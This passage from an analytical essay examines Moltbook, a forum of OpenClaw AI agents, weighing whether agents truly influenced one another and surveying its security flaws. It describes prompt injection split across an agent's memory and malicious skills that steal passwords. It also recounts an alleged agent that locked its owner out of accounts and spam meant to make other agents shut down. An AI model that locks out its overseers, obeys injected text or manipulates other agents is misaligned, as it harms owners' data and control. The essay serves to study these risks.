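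He illustrated the argument with a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. The man keeps asking what a real barbarian would do, and plays the part so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. By then it makes no practical difference whether he is role-playing, and the same is true of an agent that carries out a plot it was only pretending to make.

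After going through the forum in detail, Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten that Moltbook was "not too real yet". Agents founded religions, political movements and mafias, but rarely continued them. Most projects attracted no other agents, or only one or two that promised to help and then did nothing.

Alexander found a few exceptions. One agent offered others a dollar in crypto to review a product and post about it, and at least one seems to have been paid. Eudaemon_0 picked up a distinction between *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (showing off) from the agent that reminded an Indonesian family to pray, and then brought it up constantly. Alexander suspected that Eudaemon_0's owner's messaging app kept the other agent's messages permanently in its prompt, which would mean the software caused much of the influence.

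He also looked for owners who had revealed their prompts. He found only four, and most of their prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". He thought that unexpected behaviour after such a vague prompt would be moderately interesting, but that an agent told to start a religion would only be following instructions.

Alexander's test is the most useful to come out of the early debate, because he specified what evidence would change his mind. He said that even a small strike on 1 March would count, but nobody has reported one. The closest thing to his memory example is the software module based on Crustafarianism's tenets, though a human developer published it and it is unclear how much agents contributed.

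However, a failed project can still have effects. People bought tokens because of Moltbook, and many who bought MOLT near its peak lost money, whether or not any agent followed through on anything. Moltbook posts probably affected the outside world more often through the people who read them than through other agents.

Alexander blamed the abandoned projects mainly on the models' limited time horizons. He put Claude Opus 4.5's at four hours, meaning that it can complete about half of the tasks that take a human four hours. That may be part of the explanation, but the agents' software also made them forget the forum between visits.

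### Whether public posts could settle the question

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies manipulation on social media, analysed about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. According to Li, it concluded that the line between human and AI authorship was "fundamentally ambiguous". It found that people could influence the content through several channels that the site's design couldn't block.

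Li objected that the institute had treated the difficulty of telling dictated posts from unprompted ones as a conclusion, and argued that the right methods could separate them. But Li's main method, which uses the timing of posts, doesn't reliably detect human control. The institute's judgement therefore holds up well for individual posts, because a dictated post and an unprompted one can have the same wording, account name and kind of timestamp.

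The Decoder quotes researchers who found the activity "fully consistent with human-controlled automation behind agent identities". Much of it is also consistent with agents choosing their own words.

Private records can sometimes resolve the ambiguity about who was behind a post. Researchers could fully document the origin of the agent Ash's post about its "nuclear option" because they had the owner's instructions and the agent's records. Owners could settle many other cases by publishing their prompts and logs. Public data can also show some changes in the population as a whole, such as the drop in posting after Moltbook reworded its heartbeat file, even if it can't show who was behind a given post.

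### Four requirements for a society of agents

In November 2026, Lee and colleagues set out what a population of agents would need in order to count as a society. They argue that no existing system fully qualifies. Each of their four requirements excludes something that might otherwise look like a society:

| Requirement | What it means | What it excludes | Judgement on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
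| Individualized objectives | Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against other agents or the platform | A planner, a coder and a reviewer that all serve one project | Limited evidence |
| Rules and governance | A shared system sets what agents may do and what happens if they break the rules | Agents that meet on the open internet with no common rules | None given |
| Autonomy | The agents make most of the decisions, although a user may set the goal | Trading programs that follow fixed strategies | Limited evidence |
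| Scale and complexity | Many agents interact over time and produce patterns that no single agent explains | Chatbots that serve billions of people but don't affect one another | Strong |

Agents can meet the first requirement without having unique objectives. A thousand agents that each try to maximise their own profit would meet it, because each would pursue its profit at the others' expense. An agent can also follow instructions and still be autonomous. Lee and colleagues describe a market of trading programs as a society of the firms that run them, and a Moltbook made up entirely of minting scripts would likewise be a society of the scripts' owners.

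They give Moltbook low marks for autonomy and separate objectives because outsiders can't see the prompts. Nobody can tell from public posts how far an agent decided for itself or whether it had a stable goal different from other agents' goals. The low marks reflect this lack of evidence, and the agents may have had more autonomy than anyone can show.

The high mark for scale and complexity seems generous. Moltbook had enough agents, but the requirement also includes sustained interaction. Most comments received no reply, few pairs of agents commented on each other's posts, and there is little evidence that contact changed what agents wrote later. In these respects, Moltbook resembled the chatbots that Lee and colleagues exclude. The requirement should probably be split in two, and Moltbook would meet only the part about size.

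Moltbook also had rules, including a posting limit and a ban on duplicates, but enforced them unevenly. Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers vary each requirement, for instance by changing how many actions an agent may take or how often the platform checks on it. That would show which properties affect how agents behave, which researchers can't learn from a label such as "society".

### Ordinary insecurity

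Gary Marcus argued in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once* that OpenClaw was dangerous whatever the agents wanted, because language models make unpredictable mistakes and are easy to trick, and OpenClaw gives them access to nearly everything on a computer. He compared it to AutoGPT, a popular agent program from 2023 that tended to get stuck in loops and that people soon abandoned. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told him that OpenClaw was AutoGPT "with more access and worse consequences". Marcus advised anyone who cared about security or privacy not to use it.

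Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta". An agent is in danger if it can read private data, is exposed to text from strangers and can send information out. Both Platformer and Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* cite a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that OpenClaw's lasting memory makes this worse. An attacker can split an instruction across several harmless-looking pieces of text, which the agent saves and later combines.

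This argument has the best evidence. Researchers showed that the live site's database was open, and criminals distributed malicious skills that stole passwords. The argument also doesn't depend on who wrote the manifestos. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that the conversations between agents were "mostly performative" but that the site was a live demonstration of known risks.

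The main reply is that the worst predictions did not come true on Moltbook itself, where nobody has documented a mass takeover of agents or a theft through a particular post. Some of the flaws were also easy to fix. Moltbook closed its database within hours, and a more careful developer would not have left it open.

Prompt injection is harder to fix, because an agent has to read other people's text to be of any use on a forum. Mowshowitz suggested connecting an agent to Moltbook or giving it private information, but never both. This would protect the owner's data but remove most of what makes a personal agent worth having.

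Willison expected people to keep taking bigger risks until something terrible happened. He thought OpenClaw-style software was the most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Each risky use that ends well makes the next one seem safer. His prediction is plausible but hard to test, because he gave no date and a year without a disaster wouldn't disprove it.

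### When a human gave the order

Many people who showed that a human was behind a Moltbook post concluded that the post didn't matter. That is reasonable if the question is what models do when left alone, but it doesn't follow if the question is whether the agents can do harm.

The owner of the Moltbook account samaltman said that he had told his agent to "save the environment" and that it began spamming other agents with advice to save water by writing less. When he tried to stop it, he said, it locked him out of his accounts, and a friend had to unplug the computer. AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* reported the lockout as an allegation. Alexander didn't believe the story, and Mowshowitz guessed that it began as a joke and then got out of hand.

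Nobody disputes that the samaltman account posted spam on hundreds of threads, including text meant to make other agents shut themselves down. An agent that obeyed would have shut down whether samaltman had gone rogue or its owner had planned the spam.

Agents also let one person do more. An owner writes an instruction once, and the heartbeat repeats it for as long as the computer stays on. The accounts that flooded the site on 5 February posted tens of thousands of comments in a day, more than their operator could have typed.

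An agent whose owner means no harm can still do harm on another person's instructions, without any aim of its own. Sushant Gautam of Simula warned that other agents could influence an agent to reveal sensitive information or misuse a wallet.

The remedy does depend on whether humans control the agents. If a few people are behind most of the abuse, a site can ban their accounts and courts can hold them responsible. If models behave the same way under ordinary prompts, banning accounts won't help much, and developers have to change the models.

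### What has changed since January

Alexander expected his verdict to go out of date. In February he wrote that agents' time horizons, then four hours, were doubling every five months and would reach about 16 hours by December. He acknowledged that the figure comes from programming tasks and may not apply to other work. Agents have become far more capable since then, and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

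The effects seen in early 2026 were weak, but a similar population of agents might have stronger ones now. An agent that gave up on a project after one post in January might now build the project's website, answer replies and keep working for weeks. An agent running a scam could rewrite its messages until one worked.

More capable models won't necessarily make an agent network more dangerous or more like a society. They may be better at recognising attacks, and even a capable agent can't answer a reply it never sees. The main tests of whether Moltbook agents influenced one another used posts from January and February, so they provide little evidence about the models that agents run on today.

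Alexander was also unsure whether the agents' safety training would hold. Some were already writing fairly good imitations of evil plots. As they became more competent, he thought they might recognise a workable plot as real and refuse to continue, or their training might fail because the forum was so unlike the conversations they were trained on. In January the agents seldom followed through on anything, so their behaviour then can't show which outcome is more likely.
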